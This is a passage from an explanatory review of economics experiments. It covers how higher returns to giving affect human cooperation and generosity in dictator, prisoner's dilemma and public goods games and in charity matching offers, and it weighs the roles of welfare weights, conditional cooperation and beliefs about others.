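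Fisman and colleagues then fitted the same utility function to the 45 students who were neither almost completely selfish nor very inconsistent.

| Estimated ρ | Response to a higher b/c | Students |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 | Switch from nothing to everything | 2 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | Pass a larger share of the budget | 22 |
| About 0 | Pass a constant share | 5 |
| Negative | Pass a smaller share | 14 |
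| Very negative | Equalise earnings | 2 |

About half of these students gave gradually more as giving did more good. This is strong evidence against the linear form of the theory, in which everyone with a positive welfare weight has a sharp threshold. It fits diminishing concern better, because a person with a ρ below 1 values an extra dollar for the recipient less as the recipient gets richer.

People can respond gradually and still choose consistently. Economists test for consistency by looking for contradictions, such as choosing division A when B was available, then choosing B when A was available with tokens to spare. Only 18 of Andreoni and Miller's students ever contradicted themselves, directly or through a chain of choices, and for 14 of them a tiny change would have removed the contradiction. A student choosing at random would have had a 78 per cent chance of at least one contradiction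 in eight decisions. Fisman and colleagues set a harder test, and most of their students also came much closer to consistency than random choice would. People seem more consistent in these dictator games than in Gächter and colleagues' prisoner's dilemmas, where about a third cooperated at low efficiency and defected at high efficiency at least once. But a dictator can adjust a gift slightly, whereas a player in a prisoner's dilemma has only two options.

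People who choose consistently within one set of decisions may not show the same preferences in another. The review by Capraro and colleagues describes an experiment by List in which a dictator with $10 could give up to $5 to a recipient who had $5. About 70 per cent gave something, and many gave $2.50. When List also allowed dictators to take a dollar from the recipient, the peak at $2.50 disappeared, although only 20 per cent took the dollar. Preferences that depend only on final earnings can't explain why many dictators no longer wanted to make a gift that was still available.

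Andreoni and Miller nevertheless apply their estimates to public goods games. They treat a contributed unit as a gift that costs the giver 1 − m and brings one other person m, where m is the MPCR. With their types and fitted curves, this implies average contributions of about 18 per cent of the endowment at an MPCR of 0.4 and 36 per cent at 0.8. Goeree and colleagues' students contributed 20 and 42 per cent. The predictions are this close partly by luck, because the calculation ignores two of the three people who benefit and the money that all three already have. Counting the benefit to all three raises the predictions to about 30 and 45 per cent. Either way, preferences measured without strategic interaction imply that contributions rise by 15 to 18 percentage points when the MPCR doubles from 0.4 to 0.8.

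### Eleven prisoner's dilemmas for each person

Engel and Zhurakhovska tested whether individuals switch from cooperation to defection at some threshold in the prisoner's dilemma. Their 96 students in Bonn each chose in eleven games that differed only in P, the payoff from mutual defection, and received no feedback between games. At the lowest P, a player facing a defector earned as much by cooperating as by defecting. At the highest P, mutual cooperation paid no more than mutual defection. Defection increased steadily with P, and 84 of the students (87.5 per cent) behaved consistently, cooperating up to some value of P and defecting above it, including many who cooperated in all the games or in none.

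This behaviour is more regular than that in Gächter and colleagues' eight games, perhaps because people can easily find a consistent rule when a single payoff rises in equal steps.

A switching point in these games is not a welfare weight, though, because it also depends on what the player expects. P has no effect on earnings if the partner cooperates. A player who is sure that the partner will cooperate should therefore make the same choice in all eleven games, whatever their weight. For anyone less certain, the value of P at which they switch is

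[a × T + S + (q/(1 − q)) × (a(R − S) − (T − R))] / (1 + a)

where a is the welfare weight and q is the probability that the partner cooperates. Suppose that T is 10, R is 8 and S is 0, and that a player has a weight of 0.5. The player switches to defection at a P of about 3.8 if they think the partner has a 25 per cent chance of cooperating, and at about 7.3 if they think the chance is 75 per cent. Two people with the same concern for others can thus have very different switching points.

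Students guessed how many people in their session had cooperated in one of the games, and those who guessed higher numbers cooperated at higher values of P. They guessed after choosing, so some may have adjusted their guesses to fit their choices.

Engel and Zhurakhovska also measured generosity in a separate dictator game. Generosity alone didn't predict cooperation, but once they held expectations and attitudes to risk and loss constant, the more generous students cooperated less. Their explanation is that people who dislike being ahead often dislike being behind even more, and defecting protects them from being exploited. If each person put a fixed weight on others' welfare, the more generous students should have cooperated more, because the same weight would apply in both games.

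### Matching grants

Charities often announce that a large donor will match what other people give. With a 1:1 match, each donated dollar brings the charity two dollars, and with a 3:1 match it brings four. *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving* (Karlan and List, 2007) tested whether the size of the match matters by writing to 50,083 previous donors to a liberal non-profit organisation in the United States. A third received an ordinary letter, and the rest received one offering a match of 1:1, 2:1 or 3:1, assigned at random.

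Offering a match increased the share of people who donated by 22 per cent and the amount raised per letter by 19 per cent. But the larger matches raised no more than the 1:1 match. Almost all the effect came from states that had voted for George W. Bush in 2004, where the match increased donations per letter by 55 per cent.

Thresholds would also produce smaller and smaller effects, so people may still respond to the ratio of benefit to cost even though this result seems to contradict that. Suppose a person gives a first dollar if the weight they put on the charity's income exceeds c/b. The required weight is 1 without a match, 0.5 with a 1:1 match, 0.33 with a 2:1 match and 0.25 with a 3:1 match. If weights are evenly spread, moving from 1:1 to 2:1 attracts a third as many new donors as the first match did, and moving from 2:1 to 3:1 attracts a sixth as many. Those would be increases of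 about 7 and 4 per cent, after the initial 22 per cent. About 11,000 people received each offer. If 2 per cent of them donated, the standard error of a comparison between two offers would be about 9 per cent of the response rate, which makes the comparison too imprecise to detect such changes.

A match is closer to the multiplier k in the transfer game than to the multiplier r in a public goods game, because the donor gets nothing back and a dollar given costs the same whatever the match. In both games the experimenter certainly multiplies what players give, but a donor may suspect that the matching money will reach the charity whether or not they give, or that it never will. Higgs (2024), in *Increasing Charitable Donations Using Subsidies*, argues that the response to a match depends on how likely donors think the charity is to receive the matching money. The offer may also persuade people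 that the cause is important, which would explain why having a match mattered more than its size. Also, someone who wants a charity to receive $100 can give $50 with a 1:1 match and $25 with a 3:1 match, much as an equaliser gives fewer tokens when each is worth more.

Other experiments have found larger responses to price on average. *Revisiting the Price Elasticity of Charitable Giving* (Clochard, Dey and colleagues, 2025) combined 137 estimates from 26 papers that varied the price through matches or rebates. The price is what the donor pays for each dollar the charity receives, so a 1:1 match and a 50 per cent rebate both lower it from 1 to 0.5. In the threshold theory, the two should have the same effect, because one doubles the benefit and the other halves the cost. But the average elasticity of the charity's total income was −2.44 for matches and −0.73 for rebates.

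This need not mean that donors care more about benefits than costs. If donors write the same cheque whatever the offer, a 1:1 match doubles the charity's income, while a rebate leaves it unchanged. Under the formula that Clochard and colleagues use when a paper reports no elasticity, that doubling is an elasticity of −2. The elasticity of the cheque itself is therefore more informative, and its simple average is similar for both schemes, at −0.63 for matches and −0.73 for rebates. In Karlan and List's experiment, it was −0.30, and roughly zero between the three match ratios. Clochard and colleagues also find signs of publication bias, so the true averages are probably closer to zero.

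### Does a preference for efficiency predict cooperation?

If people cooperate because they want to raise total earnings, those who choose the larger total in a separate decision should cooperate more. Capraro and Rand tested this in 2018. *Preferences for efficiency, rather than preferences for morality, drive cooperation*, by Capraro, Rodriguez-Lara and Ruiz-Martos, describes and extends their experiment. After a prisoner's dilemma, participants played a trade-off game in which each chose between two ways of paying three people, themselves included. In the later study, one option paid everyone 13 cents. The other paid the chooser and one other person 13 cents and the third person 23 cents. This second option raised the total at no cost to the chooser but made earnings unequal.

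Some participants saw the efficient option labelled "be generous" and the equal one "be ungenerous", while others saw the equal option labelled "be fair" and the efficient one "be unfair". People who had cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma tended to choose whichever option had the favourable label. Someone who preferred efficiency would have chosen the larger total under both sets of labels, and someone who preferred equality would have chosen the equal payments under both. Capraro and Rand concluded that people cooperate mainly because they want to do the right thing.

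One objection is that the labels showed participants which option the experimenters approved of, and participants may simply have complied. Capraro, Rodriguez-Lara and Ruiz-Martos reply that the labels were meant to affect choices by changing which option seemed right. A separate test found that the labels did change people's moral judgments.

The reply addresses why the labels changed choices but doesn't fully explain the link with cooperation. Someone eager to please the experimenters might choose the approved option and also cooperate, without any moral conviction. The trade-off game is also a weak measure of a welfare weight. A person with a weight of 0.05 and one with a weight of 0.9 should both choose the larger total, because it costs them nothing, yet their thresholds are 20 and 1.1. An unfavourable label could easily outweigh a small preference for efficiency without outweighing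 a large one.

Moral motives could also produce thresholds, because people may think cooperating is a stronger duty when it does more good. A fixed satisfaction from doing the right thing, however, would work like warm glow and wouldn't grow with k.

Capraro, Rodriguez-Lara and Ruiz-Martos ran the same trade-off game after a stag hunt and reached the opposite conclusion. In their stag hunt, a player who played safe earned 25 cents, two cooperators earned 40 cents each, and a lone cooperator earned 5. Cooperating is risky, but a player gains nothing by defecting on a cooperator. The table shows how many of the 436 MTurk participants cooperated in the stag hunt, grouped by their choice in the trade-off game.

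| Label of the efficient option | Chose the efficient option | Cooperated, among those who chose it | Cooperated, among those who chose equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Be generous" | 83% | 61% | 63% |
| "Be unfair" | 38% | 73% | 59% |

When the option with the larger total was labelled "be unfair", people who chose it cooperated 14 percentage points more often than those who chose equality. The researchers suggest that only people with a strong preference for efficiency would choose an option with that label. When the larger total had a favourable label, choosing it did not predict cooperation. The evidence for efficiency therefore comes from one comparison with a p-value just below 0.05, and the difference in results between the two sets of labels was not significant.

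In a second study, 61 per cent of 87 people said cooperating was the morally right choice in the stag hunt. In the 2018 research, 81 per cent of 160 people said the same of the prisoner's dilemma. The researchers suggest that people see cooperation as more moral when it costs the cooperator something, which could explain why moral motives predicted cooperation in only one of the games.

Beliefs are another possible explanation. A selfish player should cooperate in this stag hunt if they think their partner is more than 57 per cent likely to cooperate. The threshold is 46 per cent for a player with a weight of 0.25 and 29 per cent for someone who values both players' earnings equally. A preference for efficiency can therefore change someone's choice only if they think their partner is no more than 57 per cent likely to cooperate, and the experiment did not measure participants' expectations.

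## Do higher returns work by changing what people expect of others?

A higher return could raise contributions by making people more willing to give or by making them expect more from others. Some experimenters have measured the two separately to find out which it does.

### Predicting a contribution from a schedule and a belief

Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, studied 140 students in groups of four, with 20 tokens each and an MPCR of 0.4. In one part, they used the strategy method, in which each student filled in a schedule of how much they would contribute for each amount the others might contribute. The schedule determined the contribution of one randomly chosen member of each group, so students had a reason to fill it in honestly. In the other part, students made ordinary contributions over ten rounds and stated how much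 they expected the others to contribute, earning a little more if their estimates were close. A student's predicted contribution is the entry in their schedule for the amount they expected.

Averaged over all students, the schedule is roughly

contribution = 0.956 + 0.425 × others' average contribution

A player with this schedule contributes 3.1 tokens if they expect 5 from the others and 5.2 if they expect 10. Suppose a higher return raises the player's expectation from 5 to 10 and also makes them match others more closely, raising the slope from 0.425 to 0.6.

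| Slope of the schedule | Contribution if the player expects 5 | Contribution if the player expects 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.425 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| 0.6 | 4.0 | 7.0 |

The player's contribution rises by 3.9 tokens. The change in belief adds 2.1 tokens (55 per cent of the rise) at the old slope, but 3.0 tokens (77 per cent) at the new slope. When both willingness and expectation change, the share due to beliefs therefore depends on which slope is used. If the schedule stays the same, beliefs account for the whole increase.

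Students' contributions followed their beliefs about others' contributions more closely than their schedules implied. Contributions were 0.24 tokens higher for each extra token the schedule predicted, holding beliefs constant, and 0.67 tokens higher for each extra token students expected from others, holding the schedule's prediction constant. For a player with the average schedule, expecting five more tokens from others would thus go with contributing 3.8 more (0.77 per token), instead of the 2.1 in the schedule. Fischbacher and Gächter suggest that some students gave extra to encourage others. Stated beliefs may also have partly reflected what students had decided to give.

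### Doubling the return in groups of 3, 9 and 30

Gächter and Marino Fages (2023), in *Using the Strategy Method and Elicited Beliefs to Explain Group Size*, applied this method to the return. They recruited 936 people aged 18 to 25 on Prolific and gave each of them 10 tokens. Each participant faced one combination of group size (3 or 9) and MPCR (0.4 or 0.8). Participants first filled in a schedule, then made a single ordinary contribution and stated what they expected others to contribute. A second study of 1,200 people compared groups of 3 and 30. It used multipliers of 1.2 and 2.4, so the MPCR was again 0.4 or 0.8 in groups of 3, but 0.04 or 0.08 in groups of 30.

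The usual strategy method works less well in large groups because only one member's schedule counts. A given schedule has a one in three chance of counting in a group of three but only a one in 30 chance in a group of 30, which makes the question almost hypothetical. Gächter and Marino Fages therefore also tested a version in which each member's schedule has a one in two chance of affecting their own earnings, whatever the group size. The computer draws separately for each member. The drawback is that members no longer share one pool. If two members' schedules are both drawn, each pays for their own conditional contribution but neither benefits from the other's.

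The proportion of each type of person differed little between returns. In the first study, about 81 per cent were conditional cooperators and 5 per cent were free-riders. The table shows how much the averages rose, in tokens out of 10, when the return doubled. The schedule columns give the rise in the average of all eleven schedule entries.

| Groups | b/c | Schedule, usual method | Schedule, scalable method | Belief | Contribution |
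|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of 3, first study | 1.3 to 8 | 0.52 | −0.08 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Groups of 9, first study | 5.3 to 32 | 0.19 | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.62 |
| Groups of 3, second study | 1.3 to 8 | 0.58 | −0.02 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Groups of 30, second study | 1.2 to 2.5 | −0.16 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.47 |

Gächter and Marino Fages conclude that a higher return works by raising beliefs and not by changing willingness. The table supports the claim about beliefs better than the claim about willingness. Averaged over the four rows, contributions rose by 0.75 tokens and beliefs by 0.48. If people gave one more token for each extra token they expected from others, beliefs would account for 64 per cent of the increase. If they gave 0.77 tokens more, as in Fischbacher and Gächter's experiment, beliefs would account for about half.

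The share also varies a lot between rows. In groups of nine, beliefs hardly rose and could explain only a quarter of the increase in contributions, even with one-for-one matching. In groups of three in the second study, they could explain nearly all of it. But the changes in beliefs and contributions have standard errors of about 0.2 to 0.3 tokens, so the share in any single row is very uncertain.

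The schedules also changed a little. Of the eight changes in the table, only the two for groups of three under the usual method are statistically significant. But the average of all eight is 0.24 tokens, nearly three times its standard error. This direct effect is about a third of the rise in contributions. Groups of three showed an effect in both studies under the usual method but in neither under the scalable one, which is odd because the chance that a schedule counted was not very different (a third versus a half).

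Expectations may also determine how strongly people respond to the return. Among first-study participants who used the scalable method, the higher return raised contributions by about half a token for people who expected 5 tokens from the others, but did not raise them for people who expected fewer than 2.7. Inequity aversion predicts something similar, because a player who expects others to give nothing has no reason to feel guilty at any return. But expectations made much less difference to the effect of the return with the usual method, and almost none in the second study.

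### Does the return change how people match?

In *Conditional Cooperation and the Marginal per Capita Return in Public Good Games*, Cartwright and Lovett (2014) tested a wider range of returns. Their 96 students, in groups of four, each filled in schedules at MPCRs of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, without feedback in between. The table shows the results for the 31 students who played the standard game. The matching rate is the average slope of the conditional cooperators' schedules, and the last row gives the ordinary contribution out of 20 tokens.

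| | m = 0.2 | m = 0.4 | m = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| b/c | 0.75 | 2 | 12 |
| Conditional cooperators | 42% | 71% | 71% |
| Free-riders | 42% | 6% | 10% |
| Matching rate | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Ordinary contribution | 2.8 | 7.2 | 10.0 |

Willingness to match others' contributions rose between MPCRs of 0.2 and 0.4 but hardly changed between 0.4 and 0.8, where Fehr and Schmidt's model implies that the share willing to match should have risen from 40 to 70 per cent. The results don't fit the threshold theory either. It implies that a player whose welfare weight is above the threshold should contribute regardless of what the others do, but Cartwright and Lovett report that none of their students did.

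At an MPCR of 0.2, 42 per cent of participants still gave more when others gave more, which is also hard to explain. Each contributed token costs the giver 0.8 and brings the three others only 0.6 in total, so the group loses money. Someone would need a welfare weight above 1.33 to want to contribute, or a guilt of at least 0.8 to want to match others' contributions. Cartwright and Lovett suggest that conditional cooperators may simply be conforming or imitating.

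If so, stable schedules are weaker evidence that the return doesn't affect willingness to contribute. A person who copies the number printed beside each blank will fill in the same schedule at every return, whatever they would do in an ordinary decision. Burton-Chellew and colleagues' finding that people also match the contributions of computers supports the same conclusion.

Cartwright and Lovett did not ask students what they expected others to contribute, but we can use the students' contribution schedules to work out how much their expectations would have had to rise. Between MPCRs of 0.4 and 0.8, the conditional cooperators' ordinary contributions rose by 4.5 tokens, from 6.7 to 11.2. In their schedules, they matched about 0.8 of each extra token from others, so beliefs alone could explain this rise only if they expected others to give about 5.5 tokens more. Average contributions rose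 by 2.7 tokens. Either the conditional cooperators expected about twice the increase that occurred, or something other than matching also raised their contributions.

A player might also contribute in order to influence others. The other 65 students played a version in which one leader contributes first and three followers respond. If each follower matches the leader with probability p and otherwise gives nothing, a token from the leader adds an expected 1 + 3p tokens to the pool. Even a selfish leader therefore gains by contributing if

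m > 1 / (1 + 3p)

With p at one half, this requires an MPCR above 0.4. Given how followers responded at an MPCR of 0.8, a leader would have earned 35 tokens on average by contributing everything and 22 by contributing nothing. But the free-riders contributed only 3.3 of their 20 tokens as leaders. They either did not foresee the response or did not work out that they would earn more by contributing. Expecting others to respond is therefore unlikely to explain why contributions rise with the return.

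### Inferring beliefs that nobody measured

Fischbacher, Schudy and Teyssier (2012), in *Heterogeneous Reactions to Heterogeneity in Returns from Public Goods*, drew a conclusion about beliefs from a gap between participants' schedules and their ordinary contributions. The 228 participants played in groups of four, with 20 points each. In some games every member had an MPCR of 0.4. In others two members had 0.3 and two had 0.5, so each contributed point still returned 1.6 points to the group in total.

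| | All have 0.4 | Own MPCR 0.3 | Own MPCR 0.5 | Average of 0.3 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary contribution | 8.36 | 4.67 | 8.59 | 6.63 |
| Average of the schedule | 5.81 | 5.10 | 6.31 | 5.70 |

Unequal returns reduced ordinary contributions by 1.7 points but left the average schedule almost unchanged. Fischbacher and colleagues conclude that participants mainly became more pessimistic about what the others would give. The size of the fall is again hard to explain this way, because the average schedule rose by only about half a point for each point others contributed. Expected contributions from others would have had to fall by about 3 points, nearly twice as much as contributions did.

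Participants' schedules also differed statistically significantly with their own return. A higher own return lowers the net cost of giving, but the benefit-to-cost ratio rises only from 1.9 at an MPCR of 0.3 to 2.2 at 0.5, because the other members' returns are then lower on average. Fairness may also explain the response, since members with an MPCR of 0.5 gain more from the pool and would have to contribute 7/3 as much as those with 0.3 to equalise earnings. About a third of conditional cooperators ignored the inequality in returns, and almost none of the people who gave nothing when returns were equal began to give when they were unequal.

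Li and Noussair (2023), in *Conditional cooperation and group size*, similarly infer that conditional cooperators correctly expect more from others in larger groups. Their experiment changed the benefit to others without changing the cost of giving. They kept the MPCR at 0.7 and put 66 students in groups of 2, 4 and 8, which raised the benefit-to-cost ratio from 2.3 to 7 and then 16. The share of conditional cooperators stayed between 45 and 48 per cent and their matching rate stayed close to 0.8, but ordinary contributions rose from 4.9 to 6.8 and then 7.2 tokens out of 20.

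If we attribute to beliefs whatever the schedules don't explain, we assume that people follow their schedules when they make an ordinary decision. Fischbacher and Gächter measured beliefs and found that people's contributions followed their beliefs more closely than their schedules implied. In the experiments by Gächter and Marino Fages, beliefs rose by less than contributions did. But the calculations for unequal returns and for Cartwright and Lovett's students require beliefs to change by more than contributions. Some of the unexplained change in those experiments may therefore be a direct response to the return that the schedules didn't measure.

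### Do people's beliefs cause their contributions?

Measuring beliefs doesn't remove the problem, because a person's own choice can affect what they say they expect. Li and Noussair cite Kelley and Stahelski's 1970 observation that cooperators in prisoner's dilemmas tend to think others are cooperative, while competitive players think others are competitive. People may also report a belief that justifies what they did. Someone who has kept all their money looks less selfish if they say they expected everyone else to do the same.

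Either tendency would make beliefs seem more important than they are. Suppose a higher return makes everyone contribute one more token, whatever they expect of others. Because they assume that others are like them, they then expect others to contribute 0.6 tokens more. If people who expect one more token from others also tend to contribute 0.9 tokens more themselves, a researcher who holds beliefs constant will attribute 0.54 tokens of the increase to beliefs, although beliefs caused none of it. The estimates from prisoner's dilemmas have the same weakness.

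One solution is for researchers to change what people believe about others. At the University of Zurich, students decide each semester whether to contribute to two social funds. Frey and Meier (2004) told 2,500 randomly selected students how the student population behaved on average. They told some that a high percentage contributed. Students were more inclined to contribute the more others did. Their past decisions helped predict who would react, and some types of people did not react at all. In a follow-up, Meier (2006) found that people also responded to the number of non-contributors, but less strongly.

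These field experiments are better evidence of causation than a correlation would be, because students did not choose which information they received. But they don't show why students reacted. Students who learn that many people contribute may also conclude that the funds are worthwhile, which would raise contributions even if students had no wish to match what others do.

In *Beliefs and actions in the trust game*, Costa-Gomes, Huck and Weizsäcker (2014) tested whether beliefs affect actions. In a trust game, the first player sends money to a second player, who can return some of it. A random process changed the amount returned, and only the first player learned of the change before deciding. The change served as an instrument because it altered first players' expectations without altering what kind of people they were, and could affect the amount they sent only through those expectations.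 The estimated effect of beliefs on the amount sent was significant and about as large as the ordinary correlation suggested, so reverse causation explained little of that correlation.

The result may not carry over to public goods games. In a trust game, even a selfish first player should send more when they expect more back. In a linear public goods game, expecting more from others doesn't change what a player loses by contributing, so beliefs can affect contributions only through a motive other than self-interest. The multiplier also can't serve as an instrument for beliefs in these games, because it may affect contributions directly, and whether it does is what's in dispute. An experimenter would need to change expectations without changing payoffs, for example by telling players what earlier groups gave.

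### Can beliefs respond if nobody cares about the return?

A higher return can raise people's expectations of others only if they notice the return and think it affects what others do. People who see only one return may not think about how others would behave at a different one, and Struwe and colleagues found no change in either contributions or beliefs. Unless a higher expectation comes only from habit, it must ultimately rest on a belief that someone responds to the return itself.

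That belief could be false. Suppose everyone has the average schedule from Fischbacher and Gächter's experiment at both returns. If they all expect 10 tokens at the higher return, they contribute 5.2. Anyone who foresees this will contribute 3.2, and anyone who foresees that will contribute 2.3. Expectations and contributions agree only when both equal

0.956 / (1 − 0.425) = 1.7 tokens

This value is the same at both returns because the schedule is the same. So beliefs alone can raise contributions in a single decision only if people are wrong about what others will contribute. The only exception is a group in which everyone contributes exactly what they expect others to contribute.

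Feedback should correct such mistakes. If nobody responded directly to the return, contributions at high and low returns should move closer together as people see what others give. In van den Berg and colleagues' experiment, they moved apart because contributions fell much less at the highest return than at the lowest. So some people must have been more willing to contribute at the higher return even when they expected the same from others, or slower to stop because contributing cost them less.

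## Why did a large one-time experiment find no response?

Each participant in Struwe and colleagues' experiment saw one return, made one contribution and got no feedback. Participants contributed about as much at an MPCR of 0.4 as at 0.8, and they expected others to contribute about the same amount at either return.

The result surprised the researchers, one of whom, James Walker, had helped establish in 1984 that people contribute more at a higher return. Natalie Struwe says in the University of Innsbruck's *One-time Cooperation Decisions Unaffected by Increased Benefits to Society* that the team checked the data several times and repeated the experiment with other groups.

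### Two studies of a single decision

The experiment had 2,232 participants in two preregistered studies, meaning the researchers published their plans before collecting data. They ran the more complicated one, Study 2, first. When the return made no difference there, they designed Study 1 as a simpler test.

The main part of Study 1 had 716 participants in groups of four. Before deciding how much to contribute, they answered comprehension questions and estimated what the others would give on average, with a bonus for accuracy. An endowment of 100 units was worth £2 or €2. The table shows average contributions as a percentage of the endowment.

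| Sample | m = 0.4 | m = 0.8 | m = 0.8, half the endowment |
|---|---|---|---|
| British adults online (232) | 39.6 | 41.6 | 42.3 |
| Austrian students online (240) | 41.9 | 42.4 | 50.4 |
| Austrian students in a laboratory (244) | 45.2 | 41.0 | 48.2 |
| All three | 42.3 | 41.6 | 47.0 |

With the same endowment, contributions were 0.69 percentage points lower at the higher return (95 per cent confidence interval −6.42 to 5.04). With half the endowment, they were 4.72 points higher (−0.88 to 10.33). Neither difference was statistically significant in the combined data or in any of the three samples.

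People with 100 units contributed about 42 of them at either return. At an MPCR of 0.4, this cost the average participant a net 25 units and gave the other three group members a total of 51. At 0.8, it cost the participant 8 units and gave the others 100.

The distributions of contributions didn't differ significantly either, so the experiment showed no sign of the shift from giving nothing to giving everything that the threshold theory predicts. Contributions also varied widely, which is evidence against everyone having followed a fixed rule such as giving nothing, half or everything.

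Participants expected others to give 1.2 points less at the higher return when the endowment was the same (−5.7 to 3.2), and 1.6 points more when it was halved (−2.8 to 6.0). People who expected one point more from the others contributed 0.6 to 1.0 points more, depending on the sample, and this link was about equally strong at both returns.

People who said in a questionnaire afterwards that they wanted to increase social welfare had given 24 points more than the rest. If each of them had a threshold, more of them would have passed it at the higher return, so the gap should have been wider there. It was not significantly wider, and people mentioned the motive no more often at the higher return. However, some may have chosen a motive that suited what they had already done.

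In Study 2, each group had four providers, who could contribute, and four beneficiaries, who shared in the return but could not contribute. Seven other people gained from each contribution, so doubling the MPCR from 0.4 to 0.8 raised the benefit-to-cost ratio from 4.7 to 28. With the higher MPCR, providers' contributions were 1.6 points higher when beneficiaries were passive (−7.2 to 10.5) and 2.8 points lower when beneficiaries could send providers money (−12.0 to 6.4).

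In another condition, beneficiaries' donations raised the MPCR itself. Providers in groups that reached an MPCR of 0.8 gave 2.5 points more than those in other groups (−5.1 to 10.0). This comparison is weaker because the beneficiaries, not the experimenters, determined the return.

### The one-time results on a common scale

The table compares these results with those of other experiments in which each participant saw only one return. The prisoner's dilemmas have no single benefit-to-cost ratio, so the table gives the ratio of the transfer game with the same K-index, (1 + K)/(1 − K). The intervals for the other experiments are approximate, and those for van den Berg and colleagues and the two prisoner's dilemmas are rough estimates from sample sizes.

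| Experiment | b/c | Change in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Struwe and colleagues, same endowment | 2 to 12 | −0.7 | −6 to 5 |
| Struwe and colleagues, half the endowment | 2 to 12 | +4.7 | −1 to 10 |
| Gächter and Marino Fages, groups of 3, first study | 1.3 to 8 | +9.9 | 4 to 16 |
| Gächter and Marino Fages, groups of 3, second study | 1.3 to 8 | +9.2 | 4 to 14 |
| Gächter and Marino Fages, groups of 9 | 5.3 to 32 | +6.2 | 0 to 12 |
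| Gächter and Marino Fages, groups of 30 | 1.2 to 2.5 | +4.7 | −1 to 10 |
| Van den Berg and colleagues, first round | 1.2 to 10 | +30 | 18 to 42 |
| Capraro and colleagues, transfer game | 2 to 10 | +19 | 7 to 32 |
| Charness and colleagues, prisoner's dilemma | 1.4 to 5 | +37 | 23 to 51 |
| Gächter and colleagues, prisoner's dilemma, one game each | about 1.4 to 2.9 | +8 | 3 to 13 |

Struwe and colleagues' results conflict most clearly with the transfer game. If giving in that game kept rising at the same rate, it would rise by about 24 points between ratios of 2 and 12, which both of Struwe and colleagues' intervals exclude. But the slope in the transfer game is uncertain, and the true rise could be as small as 8 points. The interval for the comparison with the same endowment excludes an 8-point rise, but the interval for the comparison with half the endowment does not. The same applies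 to the effect of efficiency in Gächter and colleagues' prisoner's dilemmas, which is also 8 points.

The result is also hard to reconcile with several theories. For the same group size and returns, Goeree and colleagues' model of altruism with random mistakes predicts a rise of 27 points, or 17 points without altruism. In Fehr and Schmidt's model of inequity aversion, the share of people willing to match others' contributions rises from 40 to 70 per cent. If the additional 30 per cent had begun to match an expected contribution of about 42 per cent, the average would have risen by about 13 points. Both intervals exclude all three predictions.

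### Could the experiment have missed an effect?

Struwe and colleagues planned each sample to detect a difference of 15 points, and the combined data had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 8 points. Earlier experiments had found first-round differences of 17 to 30 points between low and high returns, so low statistical power can't explain why no effect of that size appeared.

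A smaller effect remains possible. Struwe and colleagues say they can rule out effects of 8 points, but 8 points is the smallest effect they were likely to detect. The data don't rule out an effect of that size, because the interval for half the endowment includes increases of up to 10 points.

A fourth sample in Study 1, of 236 British adults, contributed before estimating what others would give. Their contributions were 4.7 points higher at the higher return with the same endowment, and 12.1 points higher with half the endowment. The second difference had a p-value of 0.018 before correction, but Struwe and colleagues calculate in their 2023 working paper that it is 0.11 or 0.12 after correcting for their eight comparisons.

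Averaging all four samples, with more weight on the more precise estimates, gives a rise of about 1 point with the same endowment (−4 to 6) and about 6.5 points with half the endowment (2 to 11). There may have been a modest response in the second case, but not necessarily to the return, because someone who always gives 20 units contributes 20 per cent of an endowment of 100 but 40 per cent of an endowment of 50. The comparison with the same endowment avoids this problem and provides only very weak evidence of any increase.

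### Had contributions already levelled off?

In van den Berg and colleagues' groups of three, most of the first-round response occurred below an MPCR of 0.57. Struwe and colleagues' lower return, 0.4, was well below that, so their comparison was not confined to the range where contributions changed little.

However, the overlap with the steep part is smaller when measured by b/c, because only about 6 to 15 points of the curve's 30-point rise occur above a ratio of 2, where Struwe and colleagues started. The interval for the same endowment narrowly excludes even a 6-point increase, but the interval for half the endowment includes increases of up to 10 points. Chance could explain much of the remaining gap.

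The starting ratio may also explain part of the difference from Gächter and Marino Fages' experiment, where groups of three with an MPCR of 0.4 started at only 1.3. But their groups of nine started at 5.3 and contributions still rose by about 6 points, though the interval barely excludes zero. A flattening response explains the conflict with the transfer game even less well, because that game also started at a ratio of 2 and showed no sign of levelling off.

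### No other return to compare with

Struwe and colleagues suggest in the working paper that people who see only one return are not prompted to think about what they would do at another. An MPCR of 0.8 may not seem high to someone who has never seen 0.4. The students in Goeree and colleagues' experiment saw a lower and a higher return on one sheet, and gave about twice as much at the higher one.

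People respond to returns they can compare. *Equality and efficiency shape cooperation in multiple-public-goods provision problems* reports that participants who faced two public goods at once cooperated more on the one with the higher return. Deciding where to put money, however, is different from deciding how much to give.

The main objection is that people also responded in four experiments that showed each of them only one return: the transfer game, both prisoner's dilemmas in the table, and Gächter and Marino Fages' public goods game. The working paper treats the public goods game as an exception because its participants had supposedly considered both returns, but each saw only one. They had first filled in a contribution schedule, which Struwe and colleagues suspect could have changed their later decision. The other three experiments had no such schedule, so it can't explain their results.

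*Loss avoidance during social interactions* (2025) also had people make a single decision in a prisoner's dilemma after seeing only one set of payoffs. In four experiments with 1,736 participants in total, the researchers varied the payoffs to test whether people try to avoid losses, and report strong evidence that loss avoidance affects cooperation. The study did not test the benefit-to-cost ratio, but it adds to the evidence that people can respond to payoffs even when they see only one set.

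People may still respond more strongly when they can make a comparison. In Gächter and colleagues' study, the temptation to defect made a difference only among people who played all eight games. The lack of a comparison could explain why effects are smaller in one-time experiments than in within-subjects experiments, but not why the effect in this experiment was close to zero.

### No later rounds

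In Isaac and colleagues' signalling model, players contribute to encourage others to contribute later, which is more worthwhile when the return is higher. Players who decide only once can't influence later contributions, so a higher return doesn't give them this reason to contribute more.

Struwe and colleagues see support for this idea in the condition of Study 2 where beneficiaries could raise the MPCR. The beneficiaries moved first, and 62 of the 80 groups of beneficiaries donated enough to raise it to 0.8. The providers moved last and did not contribute significantly more when the MPCR was higher. But the beneficiaries were deciding whether to pay for a higher return, not how much to contribute at a given one, so their donations don't show that the providers would have responded if they had moved earlier.

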